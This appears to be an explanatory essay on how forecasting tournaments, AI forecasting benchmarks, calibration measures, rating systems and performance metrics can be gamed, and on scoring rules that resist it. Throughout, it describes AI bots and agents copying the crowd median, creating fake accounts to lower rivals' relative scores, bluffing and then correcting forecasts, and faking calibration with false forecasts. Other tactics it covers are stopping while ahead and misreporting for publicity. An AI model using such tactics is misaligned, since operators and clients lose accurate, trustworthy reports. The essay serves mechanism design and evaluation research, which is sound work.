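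The FAQ gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves yes. A participant who starts forecasting on the second day scores 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68 on successive days, an average of 27. If they had forecast only on the last day, at 80%, they would have averaged about 14 rather than 68, because the four days without a forecast would each count as 0.

Zeros for silent days encourage early forecasts only from people who expect to score above zero. Under the Baseline score that means everyone, because an honest forecaster never expects to do worse than a 50% forecast. It is different when zero stands for the crowd. The tournament rules that Metaculus (2022) describes compared each forecast with the crowd's median, so a below-average forecaster lost nothing by staying silent. To reward participation, those rules multiplied by coverage, the share of a question's lifetime for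 which a participant had a forecast standing. Each participant's share of the prize money was proportional to

$$\text{coverage} \times e^{\,\text{total score}}.$$

A bot that copied the median had a total score of zero, so its coverage was multiplied by $e^0 = 1$ and counted in full. Metaculus calculated that such a bot would have come first in a tournament on trade and won about 15% of the prize money. It warned that ten copies of the bot would almost certainly take most of the pool. Under the formula, they would win about 64% if they left the median unchanged.

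In November 2021, Metaculus began hiding the median forecast for the first part of each question. Up to the 2022 post, every tournament with a hidden period counted coverage only during that period. In the post's example, three human forecasters and a bot that copies the median compete for a $1,000 pool. The bot wins $68 if coverage counts on all days and nothing if it counts only while the median is hidden. A smarter bot can enter 50% during the hidden period and copy the median afterwards. In a preliminary analysis of two tournaments, Metaculus found that hiding the median for 20 to 30% of each question's duration would have put this second bot in the bottom half, with very little prize money.

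A modern AI agent would presumably make a decent forecast of its own while the median was hidden, then copy the median once it was revealed, so this analysis may understate how well such a bot would do today. Hiding the median for as long as the question is open would stop the copying, but Metaculus also wants to give the public good forecasts while they are still useful.

The next change came in March 2024. Sylvain, in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, explains that Metaculus dropped coverage and now ranks participants by the sum of their Peer scores, which compare each forecast with everyone else's. An unanswered question earns zero. Prize money is proportional to the square of the sum, if it is positive. A participant who joins halfway through, and would otherwise have had twice the total, gets about 25% of the prize they would have won, compared with about 39% under the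 old rules. (Squaring also affects how much risk is worth taking, as prizes often do.)

Summing scores strongly favours people who keep answering. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 participants in Metaculus's Summer 2025 Cup. It also came 37th among the 51 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so all 36 participants ahead of it were in that group. Its place in the top 7% therefore reflects the others' low participation more than its own accuracy.

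Peer scores can also reward a participant for creating fake accounts. Sempere and Lawsen note that a participant could use these accounts to make bad forecasts on the questions it answers, which would raise its own relative score. The limit of one prize-eligible bot per user doesn't prevent this, because the fake accounts don't need to win prizes.

### Spot scores in the bot tournaments

With bots, organizers could avoid most of this by leaving almost no time to wait. In the bot tournament that Metaculus launched in July 2024, each question stayed open for 24 hours and only the last forecast counted. When humans were forecasting on the same questions, the bots had to answer before the crowd's forecast became public.

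By spring 2026 the window was much shorter. Metaculus released a batch of questions each week, one every two hours, day and night, and closed each after an hour and a half. It scored the forecast in place when the question closed. Ten professional forecasters had three days for each question they shared with the bots. The bots' hour and a half came at the end of those three days, so both groups had access to the same news by closing time. Neither group could see the other's forecasts.

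In the 100-day example, waiting an hour and a half improves the expected Brier score by about 0.0001. Waiting would help more on a question about which news is about to break, but a bot usually can't know that in advance, and all its rivals can wait just as long.

Bots can also choose which questions to answer. Ranking by total score discourages skipping, but the total doesn't show whether a bot skipped hard questions or missed them because its software failed. Metaculus's own bots missed some questions because of provider outages and badly formatted answers, and a window of an hour and a half leaves little time to fix a fault.

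Removing the timing advantage didn't produce a clear winner. Of the 173 bots, the top ten averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, and their confidence intervals were about 8.5 points wide on average, so Metaculus could not separate them. A spot score counts one forecast per question, and each question has only one outcome, so luck still had a large effect on the ranking after 297 questions.

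Related questions add to the luck. Metaculus had once asked separately about mpox infections in 15 countries, where a bot that guessed right about the overall spread would have been right many times over. For the bot tournaments it proposed giving each of $N$ logically related questions a weight of

$$\frac{\log_2(N+1)}{N+1}.$$

Three related questions then count for half a point each, or 1.5 in total. When Metaculus applied such weights partway through its first bot tournament, one of its own bots rose from 13th to 6th and another developer's bot fell from 18th to 36th. Without the weights, a bot could have gained or lost a lot by answering or skipping one cluster of questions.

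### Due dates and difficulty on other benchmarks

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compares language models with human forecasters, also fixes the date on which forecasts are made. The organisers release 1,000 questions every two weeks, and developers have 24 hours to return all their forecasts. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Others come from regularly updated datasets and ask for separate forecasts at up to eight horizons, from a week to ten years, so developers can't choose to be judged only on the near future.

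The original rules required an answer to every question. A blank on a dataset question counted as 50%, and a blank on a market question counted as the crowd's forecast on the due date. Karger and colleagues admitted that some might find the second rule too generous, but they chose it so that nobody would gain an advantage merely by collecting prices from the market websites. Under this rule, a model that forecasts less accurately than the market would score better by leaving market questions blank, though they report that the top models answered every question.

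ForecastBench also provisionally scores market questions that are still open. The original rules used the squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. This gives developers who care about the live leaderboard a reason to predict where the crowd will move, even if they think the crowd is wrong. The distortion lasts until the question resolves, when the outcome replaces the crowd's forecast in the score.

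Models join at different times and so answer different questions, which makes raw Brier scores misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that the benchmark now adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs (2026)* gives the formula, in which $\text{BS}_i$ is the Brier score on question $i$, $\gamma_i$ the question's estimated difficulty and $\bar\gamma$ the average difficulty:

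$$\text{ABS}_i = \text{BS}_i - \gamma_i + \bar\gamma.$$

On market questions, according to *The copier line*, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the due date. If that price is $m$, the expected adjusted score is

$$(p-q)^2 - (m-q)^2 + \bar\gamma.$$

The score no longer contains the uncertainty term $q(1-q)$, so a participant can't improve its average by choosing questions that are nearly settled. It could still gain by choosing questions on which the market is badly wrong, so a high participation requirement still matters. A model that copies the market gets exactly $\bar\gamma$ on every question.

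Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with a statistical model that fits a separate effect for each forecaster and each question. This works only if enough forecasters have answered overlapping sets of questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that superforecasters answered one fixed set in mid-2024, while newer AI systems are answering entirely different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the comparison, but the objection is sound, because any error in the estimated difficulty of the old and new questions directly affects the measured gap between humans and machines.

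*The copier line* notes that the overall score is the plain average of the market and dataset scores, although the superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions. Each of their market questions therefore affects the overall score about nine times as much as a dataset question. A developer who could choose where to put effort would focus on the market questions.

Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues' benchmark, leaves the participant even fewer choices. It collects 20 events a day from the prediction market Kalshi, schedules the forecasts, and gives every model the same news and market prices. Each later forecast comes halfway between the previous one and the close, so if the first is 16 days before the close, the next are at 8, 4, 2 and 1 days.

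The evaluator should choose the forecast dates because timing affects whether the models or the market score better. In these results, several leading models were more accurate than the market long before an event, but the market was more accurate in the final hours because its prices reflected breaking news faster. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts from the last three hours because, they argue, these mainly measure access to the latest information. They also report the market's score as a guide to how predictable the events were. Over 1,367 events, the best of the five models they highlight had a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the market, a difference well within the margin of error.

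An evaluator can set the forecast date in the past. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) does this with questions that have already resolved, such as one dated 1 July 2026 about a British growth figure published on 13 August. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) saved web research from late October 2025 and later had models forecast from it under a false date. Gemini 3 Pro, which came out after the research, could therefore work from the same information as older models. Both methods depend on the model not having learned the outcome in training or from a stray search result.

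### Early warnings and updates

A spot score counts only the forecast in place at the scoring moment, so a participant gains nothing from being right earlier or from updating afterwards. Suppose two agents start at 50% on a 100-day question that resolves yes. One moves to 80% on day 10 and the other on day 89. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are both 0.04 if scored only on day 90. Averaged over all 100 days, the early agent scores 0.061 and the late one 0.227. The early agent's forecast would have been far more useful to a client who needed time to prepare.

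Scoring at the start has the opposite problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) ranked entrants by the forecasts that stood on 17 January. It encouraged people to keep updating during the year, but later forecasts could not affect the ranking or the $10,000 in prizes. Entrants in the bot tournaments can barely update, because each question closes an hour and a half after it opens, often weeks before the answer is known. These tournaments test how well a bot judges a new question quickly, which is only part of what a client might want from an agent that follows a situation for months.

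Asking the same question again on later dates, as Prophet Arena does, restores some of the reward for updating. But it can also restore the opportunity to copy if participants can see one another's earlier answers. Metaculus therefore proposed giving a repeated question half weight the second time it is asked and a third the third time, which also makes updates worth less than first answers. An agent that learns something between two scoring dates still has no reason to report it before the next date, unless the operator rewards information as it arrives, as some prediction markets do.

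## Rewarding honest reports made in sequence

Suppose several agents follow the same question for months and learn different things at different times. The operator wants each agent to report its honest estimate as soon as it learns something. A spot score gives the agents no reason to report early, and a time-averaged score can reward an agent for copying the previous report. The operator can address both problems by rewarding each report for how much it improves on the previous one.

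### Paying each report for its improvement

Hanson (2003) described such a payment, the market scoring rule, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*. The operator posts a starting probability, and any participant can replace the current probability with its own at any time. When the question resolves, the participant receives the score of the probability it posted minus the score of the one it replaced. Both scores come from the same proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a participant who changes the probability of the actual outcome from $r$ to $r'$ receives

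$$b\,\log_2\frac{r'}{r}$$

points, which is negative if the change made the forecast worse. The constant $b$ sets the stakes and is 100 in the examples below.

Suppose the operator starts at 50% and three participants report in turn.

| Participant | Change | Points if yes | Points if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 50% to 60% | +26.3 | −32.2 |
| Bob | 60% to 80% | +41.5 | −100.0 |
| Carol | 80% to 70% | −19.3 | +58.5 |
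| Total | 50% to 70% | +48.5 | −73.7 |

Bob's 80% counts once for Bob and once against Carol, so it cancels out of the total, as does Alice's 60%. The operator therefore pays only for the improvement from the starting probability to the last report. On a yes/no question that starts at 50%, the operator can never pay more than 100 points in total, however many participants report. Hanson (2007) likewise notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that a group costs no more than an individual. A bot that repeats the current probability earns nothing, whereas copying the median won prize money under Metaculus's old tournament rules.

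Carol loses points if the answer is yes, but if she really believes 70%, she expects to gain 4.1 points. No other report would give her a higher expected gain, because she can't change the score that the rule subtracts. This argument covers a participant who reports only once, but one who can return later may also care how its first report affects the others.

### Why overlapping information comes out early

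*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) analyses a game in which Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again. Bob reports only once, so he gives his honest estimate, which depends on what he believes about Alice's strategy. Alice can report honestly on her first turn, stay silent until her second, or mislead Bob first and correct the error afterwards.

Suppose yes and no are equally likely, and Alice and Bob each have a separate clue that is right 80% of the time. The first report moves the market's probability to 80% or 20% and earns 27.8 points on average. The second earns only 18.2 points on average, because the second clue often confirms what the market already shows. Alice would earn 9.6 fewer points on average if she waited for Bob to report first.

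Bluffing is worse. If Alice's clue points to yes and she reports 20% instead of 80%, she expects to lose 92.2 points on that report. If Bob trusts the report, he will combine it with his own clue, and she can expect to gain 80.9 points by correcting him. Overall, she expects to lose 11.3 points instead of gaining 27.8.

These clues are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. They are also conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one clue being wrong doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong. In an example from Chen and colleagues, customers each see whether their own product breaks, and the question is whether the manufacturer used good materials. Chen and colleagues prove that with clues of this kind, immediate honest reporting is the only equilibrium for any finite number of participants and turns.

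Substitutes can also encourage participants to learn sooner. In the model in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020), participants choose how much effort to put into getting a clue quickly. In an ordinary prediction market, they put in more effort when the first report accounts for more of the total value.

### Why complementary information comes out late

Now suppose Alice and Bob each privately toss a fair coin, and the question is whether both coins came up heads. The market starts at 25%. The first honest report earns 31.1 points on average. It also reveals that person's coin, so whoever reports second knows both coins and earns 50 points on average. The coins are complements, because each is worth more to someone who already knows the other. If Alice stays silent on her first turn and Bob reports honestly, she earns the 50 points on her second turn.

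Alice might also bluff. If her coin is tails, the answer is certainly no, but she can report 50% as if it were heads. A trusting Bob with heads would then report 100%, and under the logarithmic rule Alice could make an unlimited profit by correcting him. Bob therefore can't safely trust her completely.

Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium for a version where Alice's first report must either be honest or pretend that she has heads. With fair coins, she pretends one third of the time when she has tails. If Bob has heads and sees 50%, he moves only to 75%. Alice loses 58.5 points by bluffing, but half the time she gains 200 by correcting Bob, for an average gain of 41.5. She would earn the same by honestly reporting tails, so she has no reason to bluff more or less often. When her coin is heads, she also earns 41.5 points on average, compared with 20.8 if Bob believed her, because his caution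 leaves her more to correct.

The market still reaches the right answer after Alice's second turn, but anyone who relied on its probability before then is harmed. Chen and colleagues prove that if participants can keep reporting indefinitely, and their clues are independent and meet a mild condition on how informative they are, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of reports.

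Chen and Waggoner (2017) extended these results in *Informational Substitutes*. If the participants' clues are substitutes in a strong sense, which covers partial and deliberately blurred versions of each clue, everyone reports as early as possible in every equilibrium. If the clues are complements in the same sense, everyone waits as long as possible. The converses also hold. For example, if the clues aren't strong substitutes, then for some order of turns, there is no equilibrium in which everyone reports early.

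The theorems assume that participants can work out one another's clues from honest reports. This assumption fails in the purest case of complements, where Alice and Bob each hold a random bit and the question is whether the bits differ. Either bit alone leaves the probability at 50%, so the other participant can't infer the bit from an honest report. The market would stay at 50% even though Alice and Bob could answer the question by combining their bits.

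Many participants will hold both kinds of information. In another of Chen and Waggoner's examples, each of two participants knows one fact that the other also knows, and a second fact that is useless unless combined with the other's second fact. Each participant has a reason to reveal the shared fact at once and hold back the second.

The same incentives arise outside forecasting. Chen and Waggoner apply their results to machine-learning contests in which each participant replaces the current model and receives a reward equal to the reduction in error on a test example. If two participants hold datasets that are useful only together, each would rather submit after the other.

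Chen and Waggoner show that for some information, no scoring rule can turn complements into substitutes. Chen and colleagues instead suggest reducing the points for later reports, multiplying those for the $i$-th report by $\delta^{\,i-1}$ with $\delta$ below 1. With $\delta = 0.75$, Alice's 50 points for waiting until the third report shrink to 28.1, less than the 31.1 she could earn immediately. She might still bluff sometimes, since her potential gain would still be unlimited if Bob trusted her fully. But Chen and colleagues prove that in a market with two participants and independent clues, the expected gap between the market probability and the fully informed one shrinks exponentially with the number of reports. However, a participant who really does learn something late also earns less for it.

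### Correcting a calibration score with false forecasts

A single forecaster can also distort its reports over time to improve its calibration score. A forecaster is calibrated if events that it gives a probability of $p$ happen a share $p$ of the time, for every $p$ that it uses. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days for which it forecasts a 70% chance. The usual measure is the expected calibration error,

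$$\text{ECE} = \sum_p \frac{n_p}{T}\,\left|\hat p - p\right|,$$

where $T$ is the number of forecasts, $n_p$ is how many of them were $p$, and $\hat p$ is the share of those events that happened.

Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, shown here with 300 events. The first 100 are fair coin flips, the next 100 certainly won't happen, and the last 100 certainly will. An honest forecaster reports 50%, then 0%, then 100%. If the coin lands heads 55 times, the forecaster's error is $\frac{100}{300} \times 0.05$, or about 0.017, entirely because of luck.

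A strategic forecaster waits until it has seen the 55 heads, then reports 50% for ten of the events that it knows won't happen. It has now said 50% on 110 occasions, and the event happened on 55 of them, so its calibration error is zero. But those ten forecasts are useless to anyone who relied on them. The average Brier score reflects this, worsening from 0.083 to 0.092.

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that this problem affects every common calibration measure they examined. One of these, the smooth calibration error, treats nearby probabilities alike. For any series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's total error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of $\log T$. The problem therefore also arises outside contrived examples.

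Proper scoring rules avoid the problem, but they don't measure calibration. A forecaster who gives every flip of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated, yet gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every flip. Haghtalab and colleagues wanted a measure that approaches zero for forecasters like this one, stays high for miscalibrated ones, and doesn't reward lying.

Their solution is to compute the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the forecasts and average over all possible subsets. A forecaster can still add ten false forecasts to balance its surplus of heads, but it doesn't know which heads and which false forecasts will fall in the same subset. In the 300-event example, the unscaled error is 5 for the honest forecaster and 0 for the strategic one. With random subsets, the errors are about 2.9 for the honest forecaster and 2.1 for the strategic one, so lying still helps,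 but much less. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable.

In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) wanted a measure that rewards honest forecasts and also limits how much people who act on the forecasts could lose compared with relying on a constant forecast. These goals conflict because a tiny change in a forecast can reverse a decision, such as whether to take an umbrella. They prove that any measure that limits these losses and gives low errors to accurate forecasters must sometimes reward lying heavily. The conflict largely disappears if small random disturbances affect the true probabilities, so that they rarely fall exactly where a decision changes.

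If the forecaster must submit everything before seeing any outcomes, an operator can completely remove the incentive to lie. Hartline, Hu and Wu point out in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) that even then, the older measures favour a forecaster who gives every event the same probability. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE close to zero on a large sample. An honest forecaster almost never repeats a number, so the observed frequency $\hat p$ for each forecast is either 0 or 1, and the forecaster's ECE is at least one third.

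Their alternative picks a random threshold $q$ between 0 and 1 and separates the forecasts below it from the rest. In each group, it adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by $T^2$ and averages over all thresholds. The expected result is

$$\text{error against the true probabilities} \;+\; \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1-p_t),$$

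where $p_t$ is the true probability of event $t$. Honest forecasts make the error against the true probabilities zero, and no forecast can change the second term. An operator could use this measure on a benchmark like ForecastBench, which collects forecasts in rounds, as long as no outcome is known before the deadline.

Language models often give a confidence only for the answer they choose. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a truthful calibration measure for yes/no predictions doesn't stay truthful when applied to these confidences, and gives a corrected version.

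Gokul and colleagues proved that when outcomes arrive between forecasts, no perfectly truthful measure can also separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters on large samples. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives heads a 50% chance on each of $n$ coin flips, and every one comes up tails. The next $n$ events are certain to happen. If the forecaster honestly says 100% for these, the whole record looks badly miscalibrated, but if they keep saying 50%, it looks perfect. When $n$ is large enough, a measure that ignores the order of forecasts must give the dishonest record the better score. The full proof also covers measures that depend on order.

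The chance of $n$ tails in a row is $2^{-n}$, so the unavoidable gain from lying can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues build a measure that nearly reaches this limit. It leaves out smooth calibration error (now scaled by $T$) below an allowance of $T^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and ½, and adds a small multiple of the squared error. For large enough $T$, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most $1 + e^{-T^{1-2\alpha}/64}$ times the best achievable.

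The guarantee is weak for ordinary sample sizes. With $\alpha = \frac14$ and 1,000 forecasts, errors below 0.18 don't count, and the formula gives a factor of 1.6. With a million forecasts, the threshold falls to 0.03 and the factor is almost exactly 1. An operator with a few hundred questions would do better to rank forecasters by a proper score and publish calibration only as a diagnostic.

### An agent that decides when to stop looking

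So far, the participants have received their information for free. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) studies how to reward an agent that must pay to search for information and can secretly stop at any time. In the model, each period of search costs the same and may turn up a piece of evidence, after which there is nothing more to learn. The agent can also invent evidence. The operator can base the reward on the agent's reports and the eventual outcome, up to a fixed maximum value.

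Suppose an agent searches a program for a security flaw that has a 50% chance of being there. Each hour of search costs $4 and has a 20% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The operator pays $100 if the agent's final answer is correct. With each hour that the agent finds nothing, it becomes more confident that the program is safe, so another hour of search is worth less.

| Hours without finding a flaw | Chance that there is one | Value of another hour |
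|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $10.00 |
| 3 | 34% | $6.77 |
| 6 | 21% | $4.15 |
| 7 | 17% | $3.47 |

The agent stops after seven hours and reports that the program is safe. The operator might try to keep it searching longer by changing the rewards as its confidence grows. But the agent will anticipate the later rewards, so a change that strengthens its incentive to search in the eighth hour can weaken that incentive in the first.

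Li and Libgober prove that in each of three cases, the operator can get the most search possible by applying a single scoring rule to one final report. In the first, the agent learns nothing from failing to find evidence, because evidence is equally likely to turn up whatever the outcome will be. In the second, any evidence settles the question, as finding the flaw does here. In the third, only one kind of evidence can turn up, so a discovery always moves the agent's belief in the same direction.

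A single final report may not be enough when none of these conditions holds. Suppose an agent investigates whether a start-up will meet its sales target. It might find an encouraging or a discouraging document, neither conclusive. Documents are easier to find at successful companies, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the company will miss its target. If the documents are imprecise enough and finding nothing is informative enough, the operator can get the agent to search more by asking for reports along the way and reducing the available rewards over time. If the rewards rose instead, the agent could do nothing and invent a discovery later.

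Even when one final report is enough, rewarding only correct answers may not be the best rule. Li and Libgober show that the operator may need to offer a third option, which gives a smaller reward regardless of the outcome. An agent that is unsure early on can then expect some reward from starting to search.

The assumption that the operator can't see any effort is too pessimistic for many AI agents, because an operator that runs the agent on its own servers can count the agent's searches and measure its computing time. But an agent could do many searches and use a lot of computing time without looking anywhere useful, so the operator would still have to base some of the reward on the answer.

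### What changes with AI agents

The market results assume that every participant knows how everyone's information is related, but with AI agents, usually nobody knows this. Two bots that use the same language model and read the same news probably hold substitute information, while bots with access to different private databases may hold complementary information. An operator could use old questions to check whether one bot's reports improve the forecast less after the other has reported. This comparison would be misleading if the bots were already withholding information.

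An operator could also learn from experience which rewards work. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification in Online Principal-Agent Information Acquisition* (2025) studies an operator who tries different scoring rules over many rounds without knowing what the agent can learn or how much effort that takes. The agent in that model responds only to the current rule. An agent that expected to face the same operator for months might search less at first to make the operator offer higher rewards later.

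The results also assume that each participant has one identity. An operator could prevent bluffing by allowing each participant a single report, since someone who can report only once does best by being honest. A second account defeats this rule, because Alice can mislead Bob with one account and correct him with the other. She can also refuse to pay the first account's losses. In the coin example, if her coin is tails and Bob still moves only to 75%, abandoning the losing account raises her average gain from 41.5 points to 100. The operator can require a deposit large enough to cover the loss from any permitted report. Under the logarithmic rule, it also has to forbid reports of exactly 0% or 100%, because they can lose an unlimited amount.

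Finally, the participants must care only about their points. A developer might want clients to see a high probability that its product will launch on time. If the true probability is 50%, reporting 80% lowers its score by 32.2 points on average, a loss the developer may accept for the publicity. Other participants can gain points by correcting the forecast, but only if they know better and are paying attention. Prizes for the top few places also break the assumption that participants care only about points.

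An agent may also be able to influence the outcome, for example if it forecasts whether a project will finish on time while working on that project. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses a market in which Alice and Bob vote on the outcome and may also trade on it. If Bob is unlikely to trade, the price Alice sets reflects the outcome she expects. If he is likely enough to trade, she sets a price that lets them collude and split the profit. In one case with a quadratic scoring rule, a 5% chance that Bob would trade was enough for collusion.

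## Taking risks according to rank and stopping while ahead

A participant that can stop whenever it likes can finish ahead without any skill. Suppose its score starts at zero and moves up or down by one point at each step, with equal chances. After 100 steps, it has a 46% chance of being ahead. If it can freeze its score the first time it is ahead, that chance rises to 92%, because it only needs to be ahead at some point during the 100 steps.

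The 92% comes from a mirror argument. Take any path that reaches +1 but finishes below it, and swap the ups and downs after its first visit to +1. This gives an equally likely path that finishes above +1. The chance of ever reaching +1 is therefore the chance of finishing at +1 or higher, plus the chance of finishing above +1. After 100 steps the score is always even, so both of these equal the chance of finishing above zero:

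$$\mathbb{P}(\text{ahead at some moment}) = 2\,\mathbb{P}(S_{100} > 0) = 1 - \mathbb{P}(S_{100}=0) = 1 - \frac{1}{2^{100}}\binom{100}{50} \approx 0.92.$$

Freezing leaves the expected score at zero, because the 8% who never take the lead finish 11.6 points behind on average. But if 1,000 such participants all stop at their first lead, the leaderboard will show about 920 winners. Freezing also helps participants who aim for a larger lead. The chance of being at least ten points ahead is 18% at step 100, but the chance of reaching that lead at some point by then is 32%.

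### Intervals that survive early stopping

Showing an ordinary 95% confidence interval beside each score doesn't solve the problem, because the interval is valid only if the number of results is fixed in advance. If an unskilled participant with normally distributed results checks the interval after each of 100 results, the chance that the whole interval will lie above zero at least once is nearly one in five, compared with one in 40 if it checks only at the end.

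A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each result, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that this is equivalent to the current interval having at least a 95% chance of containing the true value whenever the participant decides to stop.

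One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against each possible success rate at fair odds. If a rate is the true one, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, however long the game lasts. The interval contains every rate against which the gambler has not yet done so. For a success rate, one of Howard and colleagues' formulas gives a half-width after $t$ tasks of

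$$w_t = \frac{1}{2t}\sqrt{(t+h)\,\ln\frac{t+h}{\alpha^2 h}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error and $h$ sets the number of tasks at which the interval is tightest compared with an ordinary one. The table uses $\alpha = 0.05$ and $h = 12.6$, which suits about 100 tasks. The ordinary intervals are for a success rate near 50%.

| Tasks | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
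| 10 | ±31 points | ±61 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±15 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±5.1 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±1.8 |

At 100 tasks the confidence sequence is 55% wider than an ordinary confidence interval, so an agent needs about 2.4 times as many tasks to reach the same precision. Howard and colleagues also give a version that stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

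An operator could rank agents by the lower end of this interval. An agent could still stop when its lower end peaked, but the peak would exceed its real success rate at most 5% of the time. On a board with 1,000 agents, that allows up to 50 false scores. Reducing the chance of even one such score to 5% makes the intervals about another 60% wider at 100 tasks. The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the work already done, so it doesn't protect a client if the agent chose easy tasks or has since switched to a cheaper model.

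### Sitting on a high rating

Players of rated games can stop while ahead too. Under the Elo system, a player's rating changes after each game in proportion to the difference between the result and the expected result. If the largest possible change is 16 points, the rating of a player of constant strength fluctuates around the correct value with a standard deviation of about 37 points. A patient player can therefore stop when its rating is 60 points too high. If it kept playing opponents with the same rating, it would lose about 1.4 points a game on average.

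Some sites respond by subtracting points from idle players. At five points a week, the player's 60-point excess would disappear in 12 weeks. But the player can avoid the penalty by playing one game a week, which would take about 30 weeks to halve the excess. A bot that plays ten games a day would lose half of it in three days. Subtracting points also leaves honest players underrated after a break, so the opponents they beat when they return lose too many rating points.

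The Glicko system, which the statistician Mark Glickman designed for chess, instead increases the uncertainty of an idle player's rating. If the rating's standard deviation is $\sigma_0$ when the player stops, then after $t$ idle months it is

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + c^2 t},$$

up to a maximum. With $\sigma_0 = 40$ and $c = 20$, it grows to 63 after six months. If the board ranks players by their rating minus two standard deviations, an idle player drops by 46 points without any change in its estimated strength.

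This makes sense for people, whose strength changes over time. An AI model with fixed weights plays just as well after six idle months, so increasing the uncertainty of its rating is harder to justify unless the developer can change the model behind the name. Neither kind of decay corrects for a player having chosen a lucky moment to stop. New games do correct for it, and Arena gets them by continuing to test public models whether or not their providers want it to.

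### Changing exposure after a good or bad start

A participant that must keep going until a fixed date can still change how much risk it takes. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above cash by the standard deviation of that return, gives traders an incentive to do this. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007) show in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* that traders can game this and other popular measures, and that the effect is substantial even when trading is expensive.

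Suppose a trader is halfway through a year. At normal exposure, it expects monthly returns above cash with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In the first half, its monthly returns above cash averaged $\bar r$, and their squares averaged $\overline{r^2}$. If $\bar r$ is positive, maximising the ratio for the whole year gives a best exposure for the second half of

$$x^* = \frac{\overline{r^2}}{\bar r}\cdot\frac{\mu}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

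times the normal amount. Take $\mu = 1\%$ and $\sigma = 4\%$. After a good start, with an average of 3% a month and the same standard deviation, the trader should cut its exposure to 0.49 times normal. This locks in the good months and raises the expected annual ratio from about 1.68 to 1.78. After a poor start, averaging 0.5%, it should nearly double its exposure so that the second half outweighs the first, which raises the ratio from 0.65 to 0.68. If it lost money in the first half, it should take as much exposure as the rules allow. None of this requires any new information about the market.

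The manipulation-proof measure that Goetzmann and colleagues propose is

$$\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-a)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1+r_t}{1+f_t}\right)^{1-a}\right).$$

Here $r_t$ is the trader's return in period $t$, $f_t$ is the return on cash, $T$ is the number of periods, and $\Delta t$ is the length of each period in years. The constant $a$ sets the strength of the penalty for risk. The operator chooses its value, often around 3, so that someone without special information does best by holding the benchmark portfolio.

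The measure resists manipulation because each period's contribution to the sum does not depend on what happened earlier. With $a = 3$, a period in which the portfolio doubles relative to cash contributes ¼ and one in which it halves contributes 4, and a lower total is better. If returns are independent over time, the best exposure for the second half of the year is therefore the same after a good start as after a bad one. The Sharpe ratio lacks this property because its denominator depends on how far each return is from the average return.

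### Steady gains with a rare collapse

The manipulation-proof measure, $\Theta$, is calculated only from past returns. A portfolio that beats cash by 1% a month for 99 months has $\Theta = 11.9\%$ a year. If it then loses 90% in the hundredth month, $\Theta$ falls to about −400%. A trader who deliberately chooses a strategy that will eventually take this loss therefore scores very well until it happens.

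The economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2010 how easily an unskilled fund manager can produce such a record. Each year, the manager makes a fairly priced bet that has a 10/11 chance of beating cash by 10% and a 1/11 chance of losing everything, for example by selling insurance against a market crash. The bet adds nothing on average, since $\frac{10}{11}\times 1.1 = 1$, but the manager has a 62% chance of beating cash by 10% five years in a row. In general, an unskilled manager has a $1/G$ chance of matching any record that multiplies money by $G$ relative to cash.

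Performance fees make this profitable. With a $100 million fund and a 20% fee on gains, the manager expects to collect about $1.8 million a year, or $9.1 million over five years. Holding back the whole fee until the end of the fifth year only reduces the expected total to $7.6 million.

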